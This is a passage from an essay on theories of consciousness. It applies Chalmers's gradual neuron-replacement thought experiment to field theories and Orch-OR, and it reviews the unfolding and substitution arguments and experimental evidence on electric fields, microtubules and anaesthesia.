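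Other philosophers defend the sudden disappearance. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez, whose proposal Mogensen discusses, imagine that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time at the rate

LH + H³ − H⁵

where L falls as the number of active neurons falls. H settles where this rate is zero. When L is 0, H can settle at 1, and as L falls to −0.25, that resting value drops only to about 0.71. If L falls any further, H can settle only at zero. A tiny loss of neurons could therefore extinguish a fairly vivid experience without any jump in the underlying law. Mogensen replies that they give no positive reason to think vividness follows such an equation, and that even here H passes through all the values between 0.71 and zero on its way down.

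### Mogensen's borderline cases

Mogensen proposes that the people in the middle of the series are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. Suppose that Anna's total experience, including her pain, is a pattern of brain activity that spans many regions. As the surgeons add chips, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, although there is certainly no bronze of anybody else. In the same way, it becomes indeterminate whether Anna has her original throbbing pain, although she definitely doesn't have a mere twinge instead. Nobody in the series is both definitely conscious and wrong about what they feel, and there is no particular swap for which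 it is true that the pain was present before and absent after.

This requires two controversial assumptions. One is that experience has borderline cases, which Chalmers doubts. Mogensen argues that evolution led from single cells to human beings in such small steps that a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious organisms would be very hard to believe in, unless everything is conscious or nothing is. He adds that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so insisting that experience is not vague comes close to assuming that experience isn't brain activity.

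The other assumption is holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. If holism is false, surgeons could first replace all the neurons that encode visual information. Anna would then definitely still feel her tooth and definitely see nothing, while telling the dentist that his glove was blue. A holist can deny that she would lose her sight while still feeling her tooth. Some neuroscientists reject holism because they think activity in the visual areas is enough by itself for visual experience. But Mogensen points out that such activity need not be available for people to report, so this view also undermines Chalmers's assumption that people can judge their experience accurately.

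Mogensen offers a different comparison for anyone who thinks that even vague words have a precise but unknowable cut-off. Someone copies the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but it describes equally bright socks until there is no sentence left. If experience works like this, the physical basis of Anna's experience could wear away while what she experiences stays vivid until the last moment. Her experience would then vanish at a single swap, but this would not be mysterious.

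### Searle's patient

Searle can't easily use the proposal about borderline cases, because in chapter 4 of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* he calls consciousness "an on/off switch", although once it is on it works like a dimmer. Anna's pain could therefore grow fainter through the series, but at every stage she would be either conscious or not. He does seem to accept holism, since Mogensen quotes him describing experiences as "bumps or forms or features" in a unified field. The comparison with handwriting suits an on/off switch better, but it concerns experiences that represent something, as sentences do, and Searle says in the same chapter that pain does not represent anything beyond itself. So the comparison might help him with the experience of the dentist's blue glove, but not with the toothache.

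Searle describes a patient partway through the series of replacements whose voice reports a red object while they silently panic about going blind. Chalmers replies that there is "simply no room" for this thought in neurons that are behaving normally, and that Searle surely doesn't believe the chips are having it. Searle might answer that the chips lack the causal powers of the neurons they replaced, and that this changes what the remaining neurons can cause. But a loss of causal powers would explain only why the patient had fewer thoughts, and the thought that they are going blind is a new one.

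The details of Searle's story give him a better defence. He says that the chips duplicate only "certain input-output functions of the brain", and he supposes that the regions responsible for consciousness are deteriorating. He doesn't say that each chip copies a neuron. The chips could carry signals from the eyes to the speech muscles by a new route, so that the surviving neurons receive nothing from the eyes and no longer control the mouth. Those neurons would be in a different state from a healthy person's, and they might well produce the thought "I'm going totally blind" without being able to express it. This case is coherent, but it isn't part of Chalmers's series, because the patient's functional organisation has changed. Chalmers makes the same point about Searle's paralysed patient.

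So a patient whose speech no longer expresses their thoughts can't be a functional duplicate at the level of neurons. If Searle wants functional duplicates partway through the series, he has to describe them as Chalmers describes Joe, with experience fading while their thoughts, as far as function determines them, continue unchanged. The principle that consciousness is independent of behaviour and functional role permits this, but it doesn't determine how much pain Anna would still feel after half the swaps, or whether it matters which half. Until neurobiologists identify the causal powers, Searle can only assert that experience fades.

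Other biological naturalists can do slightly better. Mogensen notes that his reply works for any theory that requires a biological basis for experience, because what counts as biological is vague too. Seth could therefore treat a half-silicon brain as a borderline case if he accepted holism. That would explain why there is no sharp line, but it wouldn't identify which properties of living tissue matter most.

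### Chips that emit the field and chips that calculate it

Field theories have more definite implications for the middle of the series, although these are inferences from the theories, not statements by McFadden or Pockett. The implications depend on what the chips do.

If each chip emits the same electromagnetic field as the neuron it replaces and responds to the total field as the neuron did, the replacements don't change the field in Anna's head. Both theories therefore imply that her toothache continues throughout and that the final silicon brain is conscious. Chalmers would agree, and he could count the field as part of the brain's functional organisation, just as he counts glia if they play a role in it.

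A field theorist can also use the brain's electromagnetic field to distinguish changes of material that alter experience from changes that don't. Replacing one sodium ion with another leaves the field as it was, but replacing neurons with chips that produce no such field changes it. This answers a challenge that Chalmers poses to anyone who thinks the brain's materials matter. The molecules in a living brain change all the time, so if a change of material can alter experience, our own experiences might be switching back and forth right now without our noticing. Chalmers thinks that only functional organisation provides a principled way to tell which changes matter.

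Suppose instead that the chips calculate the field but don't produce it. Take a group of 1,000 neurons that fire in step and together add 0.5 millivolts to the voltage across nearby membranes. When the surgeons have replaced 500 of them, spread evenly through the group, the real field adds only about 0.25 millivolts. A remaining neuron that needs 0.3 millivolts from the field to reach its threshold would no longer fire. To keep Anna talking as before, the engineers would have to supply the missing 0.25 millivolts to the neurons as well as to the chips. They could inject small currents, but these also produce fields, so the engineers would have to arrange them in a way that didn't rebuild the original pattern. By the end of the series, the calculation has replaced all the effects the real field had on firing.

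When half of Anna's brain has been replaced, what she feels depends on which property of the field matters. If the strength of the field determines the strength of the pain, her pain has faded and she is in Joe's position. But Pockett identifies an experience with the shape of a field pattern, which stays the same when the pattern is half as strong everywhere. McFadden emphasises the information in the field, and a radio programme contains the same words at half the volume. On either view, Anna's pain might stay vivid until the pattern was too weak to distinguish from background activity.

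McFadden also requires that the field influence what a person does or reports, and he counts only the part that does so as conscious. A field half as strong can affect only neurons that are about half as far from their thresholds, so it triggers roughly half as many, and the calculated voltages trigger the rest. The field's influence on Anna's speech therefore shrinks with each round of surgery, and any awareness that outlasts this influence is, in the terms of McFadden's 2002 paper, mute.

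This account of the middle cases is principled because it ties the change in experience to something engineers could measure at every step. Anna could still be wrong. If the surgeons replaced her visual areas first, the patterns for colour would disappear while those for pain remained, and she would go on describing the blue glove. A field theorist can explain her mistake, because in an ordinary brain the field that is the experience helps to cause the report, and the surgeons have replaced that cause with a calculation. This gives Block's charge some physical content, since the surgery has broken a causal link between Anna's experience and her reports, even though her functional organisation is intact.

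### Rarer collapses

If Penrose is right that collapse is noncomputable, the series can't be completed, because no digital chip could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers accepts that a silicon duplicate would then be impossible, but says this would not count against his principle, which applies only to systems that share our organisation. The series becomes a problem for Orch-OR if collapses are random or computable.

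The middle cases then follow from the rule that a smaller gravitational self-energy takes longer to produce a collapse. In the estimates of Hameroff and Penrose, the self-energy is proportional to the number of tubulins, so if surgeons replace half of the neurons involved, the collapse takes 50 milliseconds instead of 25 and Anna has 20 conscious moments per second instead of 40. Hameroff and Penrose also mention that self-energy might depend on the square of the mass if the whole displacement is coherent, in which case halving the number of tubulins would quadruple the time. They don't discuss brain replacement, but the arithmetic is simple:

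| Share of the tubulins left | Collapse time if self-energy is proportional to their number | Collapse time if it is proportional to the square |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds |
| Half | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| A tenth | 250 milliseconds | 2.5 seconds |
| A hundredth | 2.5 seconds | about 4 minutes |

The conscious moments would probably stop long before the surgeons finished. The longer a superposition takes to collapse by itself, the more likely it is that contact with its surroundings will trigger a random collapse first. If isolation typically lasted 100 milliseconds, conscious moments would become unlikely once fewer than a quarter of the tubulins were left, or fewer than half on the squared version. This change depends on the collapse time and the isolation time, which physicists could in principle measure, so it is neither a brute jump nor an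 arbitrary cut-off.

The surviving neurons used to receive the result of a collapse every 25 milliseconds and now receive one every 50 milliseconds, so the engineers would have to design the chips to supply the missing results. The chips would also have to avoid interacting with a neuron's tubulins during a superposition, since that contact could itself cause a collapse.

Half-replaced Anna might be much less confused than Joe. Mogensen mentions the hypothesis that ordinary experience consists of separate frames, with gaps that nobody would notice because nobody is conscious during them. If each of Anna's remaining conscious moments is as painful as before, she is right about how her tooth feels and wrong only about how much of the time she feels it. But Hameroff and Penrose suggest that more frequent collapses, involving more of the brain, may go with more intense experience, and they cite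 unusually fast brain rhythms in Tibetan monks who meditate. If that is right, Anna's pain becomes duller as the collapses become less frequent, and she is out of touch with it in the way Chalmers finds implausible. The remaining superposition also covers fewer neurons, so she may lose some of the contents of her experience.

The result is different in the newer version of Orch-OR, where conscious moments follow a beat between two microtubule frequencies. Replacing half of Anna's neurons would lengthen each collapse from about 10 billionths of a second to about 20, but it might not change the beat of 40 per second. If it didn't, she would have as many conscious moments as before, and Hameroff and Penrose would need another way to work out when those moments would stop.

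## What experiments can show

At every stage of Anna's surgery, engineers could in principle measure the field in her head or the time her superpositions took to collapse. But they could learn about her pain only by asking her, and they have chosen the chips so that her answers stay the same. Two published arguments against theories of consciousness in general are based on this difficulty.

### The unfolding argument

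Doerig and colleagues start from the fact that any network whose signals can travel in loops (a recurrent network) can be "unfolded" into a feedforward network with the same inputs and outputs. For example, a unit that feeds its output back to itself for five steps can become a row of five units, each passing its output to the next.

According to integrated information theory, the recurrent network may be conscious but the unfolded one is not. Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could support this claim. They treat an experiment on consciousness as a relation between inputs, such as a picture, and outputs, such as a button press or a spoken report. Stimulating the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses counts as another input. The two networks would therefore produce the same results in every experiment. Looking inside the networks would reveal their different wiring, but researchers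 can't assume in advance which wiring goes with consciousness, since that is what they are trying to find out. Either the unfolded network is conscious and the theory is false, or the theory's supporters insist that it isn't and make the theory untestable.

The argument also works for part of a brain. Suppose surgeons replaced a patient's sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant that received and sent the same spikes as the original tissue. The patient would still say that they enjoyed the sound of the rain. Doerig and colleagues describe how to build a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it smells ham. The builder adds a recurrent part with the causal structure that the theory assigns to the smell of ham, then a feedforward part that cancels the recurrent part's effect on the output.

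The unfolding argument is a much weaker objection to theories that tie experience to a material or a physical process. Doerig and colleagues note that unfolding changes a network's causal structure but not its function or "physical nature". If somebody unfolded Anna's brain using living neurons, Seth could say that the result was alive and might well be conscious, and Hameroff and Penrose could say that its neurons still contained microtubules. A field theorist would expect a difference, because the unfolded brain would have many more neurons in different places and so would generate a different field. But if fields affect firing, neurons late in the chain could influence earlier ones through the field, so the unfolded brain would not really be feedforward and might give different answers from the original.

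### The substitution argument

*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) gives a more general argument, which allows changes of material as well as wiring. It divides the data from an experiment into two parts. The experimenter uses the theory to predict what the system experiences from data about its inside, such as a brain scan, and separately infers what it experiences from data about its behaviour, usually a report. If the inferred experience is not among those the theory predicts, the theory fails the test.

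A substitution replaces one system with another that gives the same report but for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction. Anna and the copy whose chips calculate her brain's field both say "my tooth hurts", so the experimenter infers pain in both. A field theory predicts pain only in Anna, so its prediction for the copy conflicts with the inference. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data and reports can vary independently, such a substitution exists for every possible report, unless the theory predicts the same thing for every system. So either every inference from a report is wrong or the theory is already false. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) restates the argument but limits it to these universal cases, because it is less clear that a mismatch after a partial substitution should count against a theory.

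Theories at the other extreme equate experience with whatever a system can report, so the experience they predict always matches the experience inferred from reports. Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify. They think this applies to behaviourism and arguably to some functionalist theories. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that for a broad class of functionalist theories there are no substitutions at all. If so, functionalists can escape the first theorem, and theories with a physical basis look worse by comparison.

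Those theories do seem to allow substitutions, although Penrose can deny that any digital device could replace a noncomputable collapse. The others can reply that a report is evidence of experience only because of what causes it. On McFadden's theory, the field in a living brain helps to cause the words "my tooth hurts". If experimenters altered the field, the words should change, so within ordinary brains the two kinds of data do not vary independently. In the copy, a processor takes over the field's role in causing the words, so the same words are no evidence of pain. Field theorists can then accept Anna's report, reject the copy's, and go on testing their theory in brains.

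Kleiner and Hoel consider a version of this reply in which researchers trust reports only from humans. They reject it because researchers would then have to side with a theory implying that a complex animal felt nothing, even if the animal behaved as though it were in pain. That is a good reason to consider evidence from other species, but a field theorist can do so. An octopus has neurons and electric fields, and nobody built it to say what a person would say. Discounting reports from a system that was built to do so is like trusting a witness less after learning that somebody else wrote the testimony. Kleiner and Hoel's other objection is harder to dismiss. They suggest that even within human brains, magnetic stimulation might change the internal data without changing the reports.

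Experiments can test whether the brain's field affects what people say. If experimenters could change the field a great deal without changing people's reports, the field would have little to do with those reports, and the reply would fail. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, argue that integrated information theory already faces this problem, because it gives experience no causal power and so leaves us no reason to trust reports of it. Supporters of field and quantum theories need evidence that fields and collapses influence neurons.

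### Electric fields in brain tissue

Most of the evidence about fields comes from slices of animal brain kept alive in a dish. Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, used slices of ferret cortex that produced the slow oscillation, a rhythm of about one cycle per second or less, typical of deep sleep. They applied weak fields from outside, some modelled on fields the slices had generated. The rhythm grew stronger and synchronised with the applied field. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* gives the threshold for this effect as 0.5 volts per metre, or half a millivolt across a millimetre.

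The researchers also applied a field of the same strength but opposite polarity, and Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out* reports that the neurons became less synchronised. This suggests that the slice's own field, which the applied field opposed, was already having an effect. The result is therefore more important than that of adding to the field, which shows only that neurons can respond to one.

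In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) used 12 electrodes to stimulate and record from up to four neighbouring pyramidal neurons at once in slices of rat cortex. When a neuron was below its firing threshold, the electric field changed its membrane voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts. Even so, spikes became strongly locked to the field's rhythm, particularly when the field oscillated at less than eight cycles per second. Locking changes when a neuron fires, but McFadden's theory also requires the field to determine whether it fires. A well-timed spike can push the next neuron over its threshold, so changing when one neuron fires could determine whether another does.

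Other researchers have cut the connections between neurons. *Fields or firings?* attributes the strongest evidence for ephaptic coupling to Dominique Durand's team at Case Western Reserve University, including work by Chiang and colleagues in 2019 on slow waves in the mouse hippocampus. Activity can cross a complete cut through this tissue, although no synapse joins the two sides. In related experiments, reported in *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction*, researchers cut through six hippocampal slices and used a laser to start waves on one side. Waves of 5 to 50 cycles per second reached the other side, travelling at 0.10 to 0.13 metres per second. These waves were too weak to make neurons fire, so the experiments show that an electrical influence can cross the gap, but not that it would have changed an animal's behaviour.

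Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, studied animals that had to remember a location during a short delay while electrodes recorded from two frontal areas that help to control eye movements. They calculated each area's electric field and found that the two areas' fields represented the remembered locations in related ways. They found no significant match when they used the recorded voltages or the reconstructed activity of the neurons instead. They conclude that the field guides the neurons. But they didn't alter any field, and a field that merely reflected the neurons' activity would also tend to be steadier than the neurons, because it adds up the activity of many of them.

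*A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026) describes recordings from rodent and human cortex in which excitatory pyramidal neurons followed both slow and fast fields, while two kinds of inhibitory neuron mainly followed fast ones. It also describes a computer model in which ephaptic coupling made the activity of brain networks 7 to 13% more complex.

It is now reasonable to believe that the brain's fields influence its neurons to some degree, as McFadden's theory requires. The evidence that this influence has anything to do with experience is much weaker. Fröhlich and McCormick used brain slices, which cannot report experience, and the rhythm they strengthened is typical of a state in which people are mostly unconscious.

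### Microtubules and anaesthesia

Orch-OR's defenders have concentrated on anaesthesia. If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing microtubules, they should work more slowly in an animal that has been given a drug that stabilises microtubules. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in Wiest's laboratory and reported the results in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. Eight male rats breathed 4% isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas. The researchers repeatedly turned each rat on its back and counted it as unconscious once it failed to get all four paws on the ground within 30 seconds. After several sessions, they gave each rat epothilone B, a microtubule-stabilising drug that reaches the brain.

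The rats then took 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness, and seven of the eight were slower than before. Cohen's d, which compares a difference with the spread of the measurements, was 1.9, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The people timing the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug.

However, the sessions with the drug always came after the sessions without it, and rats can become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues calculate that this habituation could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds, but judging from their own data, it might explain more. They also tested four rats that never received the drug. After a break of 41 days, with sessions every two or three days, these rats slowed by 4.5 seconds per day, the same rate as the treated rats after their injections. Over the 16 days that Khan and colleagues assume, this would add 72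 seconds. The comparison is rough, because the four rats were older and had been through many more sessions. But when Khan and colleagues left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the drug's effect was only 13 to 43 seconds, and habituation could explain most of that even by their own estimate. An untreated group on the same schedule would have shown how much of the slowing was due to habituation.

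Li, You and Martyn (2025) did include such groups in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*. They randomly assigned mice to a drug or saline for at least two weeks, then raised the concentration of isoflurane in steps. The table gives the concentration at which half the mice in each group could no longer right themselves.

| Drug | Action on microtubules | With the drug | With saline |
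|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises them | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises them | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Destabilises them | 0.74% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | Not a specific target | 1.16% | 0.97% |

Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat experiment, made mice easier to anaesthetise, the opposite of the prediction. Vinblastine, which acts on microtubules in the opposite way, had almost the same effect. Paclitaxel had a small effect in the predicted direction, although little of it reaches the brain. Morphine had a larger effect in that direction.

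Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, nevertheless describe these results as broadly replicating the rat experiment. *Conscious active inference II*, a defence of Orch-OR from Wiest's laboratory, treats them as dramatic confirmation that drugs which act on microtubules interact with isoflurane. The results do support an interaction, but the two experiments gave conflicting results on whether stabilising microtubules delays unconsciousness, which is what Khan and colleagues set out to test.

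*Conscious active inference II* also gives an older argument that inhaled anaesthetics share a single target. Their strength closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil, although they are chemically very different. Half a dose of isoflurane plus half a dose of cyclopropane works like one full dose, even though the two affect a major brain receptor differently. Computer models of anaesthetics binding to tubulin reproduce the olive oil pattern. This makes microtubules a serious candidate for the target, but it is not evidence that quantum collapse occurs in them.

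Anaesthetics may also act on other targets. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that mice resisted isoflurane when researchers altered a channel that releases calcium inside cells. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review, links mitochondria to anaesthetic sensitivity. Microtubules also carry materials along neurons, so a drug that changed them might affect synapses without any quantum effect. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may be consistent with classical theories.

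### Quantum states in warm tissue

Orch-OR requires a superposition in the brain to last until it reaches Penrose's threshold. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that contact with the surroundings would destroy a superposition in a microtubule after about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied that he had assumed a separation of tens of nanometres between the superposed positions, whereas Orch-OR requires only about the width of an atomic nucleus. Khan and colleagues report the corrected figure as between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, but Ma and Wang report it as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, which is even shorter than Tegmark's. Even 10⁻⁴ seconds is 250 times too short for a collapse that takes 25 milliseconds. It would be long enough for the newer version of the theory, in which a collapse takes 10⁻⁷ seconds or less, but that version needs far more tubulins to share the superposition.

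Experiments show that microtubules have some unusual optical properties. When ultraviolet light excites tryptophan, one of the building blocks of tubulin, the energy can move from one tryptophan to another. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment in which the energy travelled 6.6 nanometres on average, but only 5.6 in the presence of the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Ma and Wang say that ordinary hopping between molecules can't easily explain such a distance. Babcock and colleagues reported in 2024 that large networks of tryptophan in microtubules show superradiance, in which many molecules emit light collectively. The effect occurred at room temperature and was stronger in larger structures.

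These results count against the view that warm, wet tissue rules out every collective quantum effect, but they fall far short of what Orch-OR requires. A distance of 6.6 nanometres is about a quarter of the width of one microtubule, and the theory needs a superposition across thousands of neurons. The experiments also concerned electrons excited by light, not the displaced nuclei that supply nearly all the gravitational self-energy in Hameroff and Penrose's estimates. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has reported that microtubule vibrations in cultured neurons can span several cells and influence their firing, which would be much closer to what the theory needs. Ma and Wang say that other laboratories have yet to establish whether these vibrations are stable, reproducible and quantum in the required sense.

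Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez looked for quantum effects in living people. They set a brain scanner to suppress the ordinary signals from hydrogen nuclei in water and still detected a small signal that followed the heartbeat. This signal was weaker when participants were asleep and correlated with their short-term memory. Kerskens and López Pérez argue that the nuclei must have become entangled, and that only another quantum process in the brain could have entangled them. Warren objects that each heartbeat moves the brain and its fluids, and that ordinary magnetic interactions between nuclei could then produce such a signal. He adds that small changes to the scanner's settings can create or abolish it. Kerskens and López Pérez reply that their controls were adequate, but as of April 2026 Ma and Wang knew of no published independent replication. Even a confirmed signal would not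 show that microtubules were responsible.

Physicists have also tested the collapse rule itself. In Diósi's version, collapses constantly jostle charged particles, which should make them give off faint radiation. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where a mountain blocks most cosmic rays. The detector found less radiation than the simplest form of the model predicts. This doesn't refute Penrose, who has not specified how a collapse unfolds and so is not committed to the radiation. *Conscious active inference II* adds that other collapse theories could replace his if experiments rule it out, which preserves the general idea but makes it harder to refute.

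### Restoring function without the physical basis

Suppose later experiments removed all these doubts and showed that a drug whose only direct effect was to stop collapses in microtubules always made people unconscious, and that cancelling the field a click produces always stopped people from reporting the click. Functionalists could accept both results because, as with Searle's feature x, the person would have lost both the physical basis and its effects on neurons.

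Nobody has an instrument that detects experience independently of what the brain does. By contrast, as Kleiner and Hoel point out, physicists testing theories of temperature can measure the motion of molecules in one way and the temperature in another, with a thermometer.

An extension of Pockett's proposed experiment would come closer to separating the two losses. After cancelling the field that a click produces, surgeons would give each neuron the small change in voltage that the field would have caused, without rebuilding the original pattern. If the field affects what the patient says, and the substitute works, the results should look like this:

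| Condition | The patient's report | According to a field theory | According to a functionalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field intact | "I heard a click" | Heard it | Heard it |
| Field cancelled | "I heard nothing" | Heard nothing | Heard nothing |
| Field cancelled, effects supplied | "I heard a click" | Heard nothing | Heard it |

In the last condition, the two sides disagree about what the patient experiences but expect the patient to say the same thing. Restoring the field and asking the patient to compare the two clicks wouldn't help, because the substitute would have sent the same signals to memory, so the patient would remember the clicks as alike. A brain scan wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because it would only show that the field was missing, which both sides already know.

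Other outcomes would be more informative. Suppose the patient could say when each click came but insisted on having heard nothing, much as people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, can point to objects they say they can't see. Field theorists would then have a striking result. Functionalists could answer that the substitute had left out some influence on the circuits behind the report. If the engineers found and supplied that influence, the patient would presumably report hearing clicks again, and the disagreement would return. If they matched every known effect of the field on the neurons and the patient still reported silence, the field would have to be doing something that current neuroscience leaves out.

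A test of this kind matters more for Penrose's view. Suppose engineers replaced the collapses in some of Anna's neurons with a digital device, and she went on talking and reasoning as well as before, however long they questioned her. This would be strong evidence that those collapses contributed nothing noncomputable to what she said. If every digital device failed while a device that used real collapses succeeded, his view would gain support. Wiest, who treats noncomputability as optional, could accept either result. But if the digital device worked, neither of them could tell from Anna's reports whether she had lost any experience.

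A field theory could gain indirect support by correctly predicting which field pattern goes with which experience for thousands of sounds and smells. People might then reasonably trust it about the patient in the last condition too. But a functionalist could predict the same experiences just as well by identifying the neural signals that produce those patterns in an ordinary brain.
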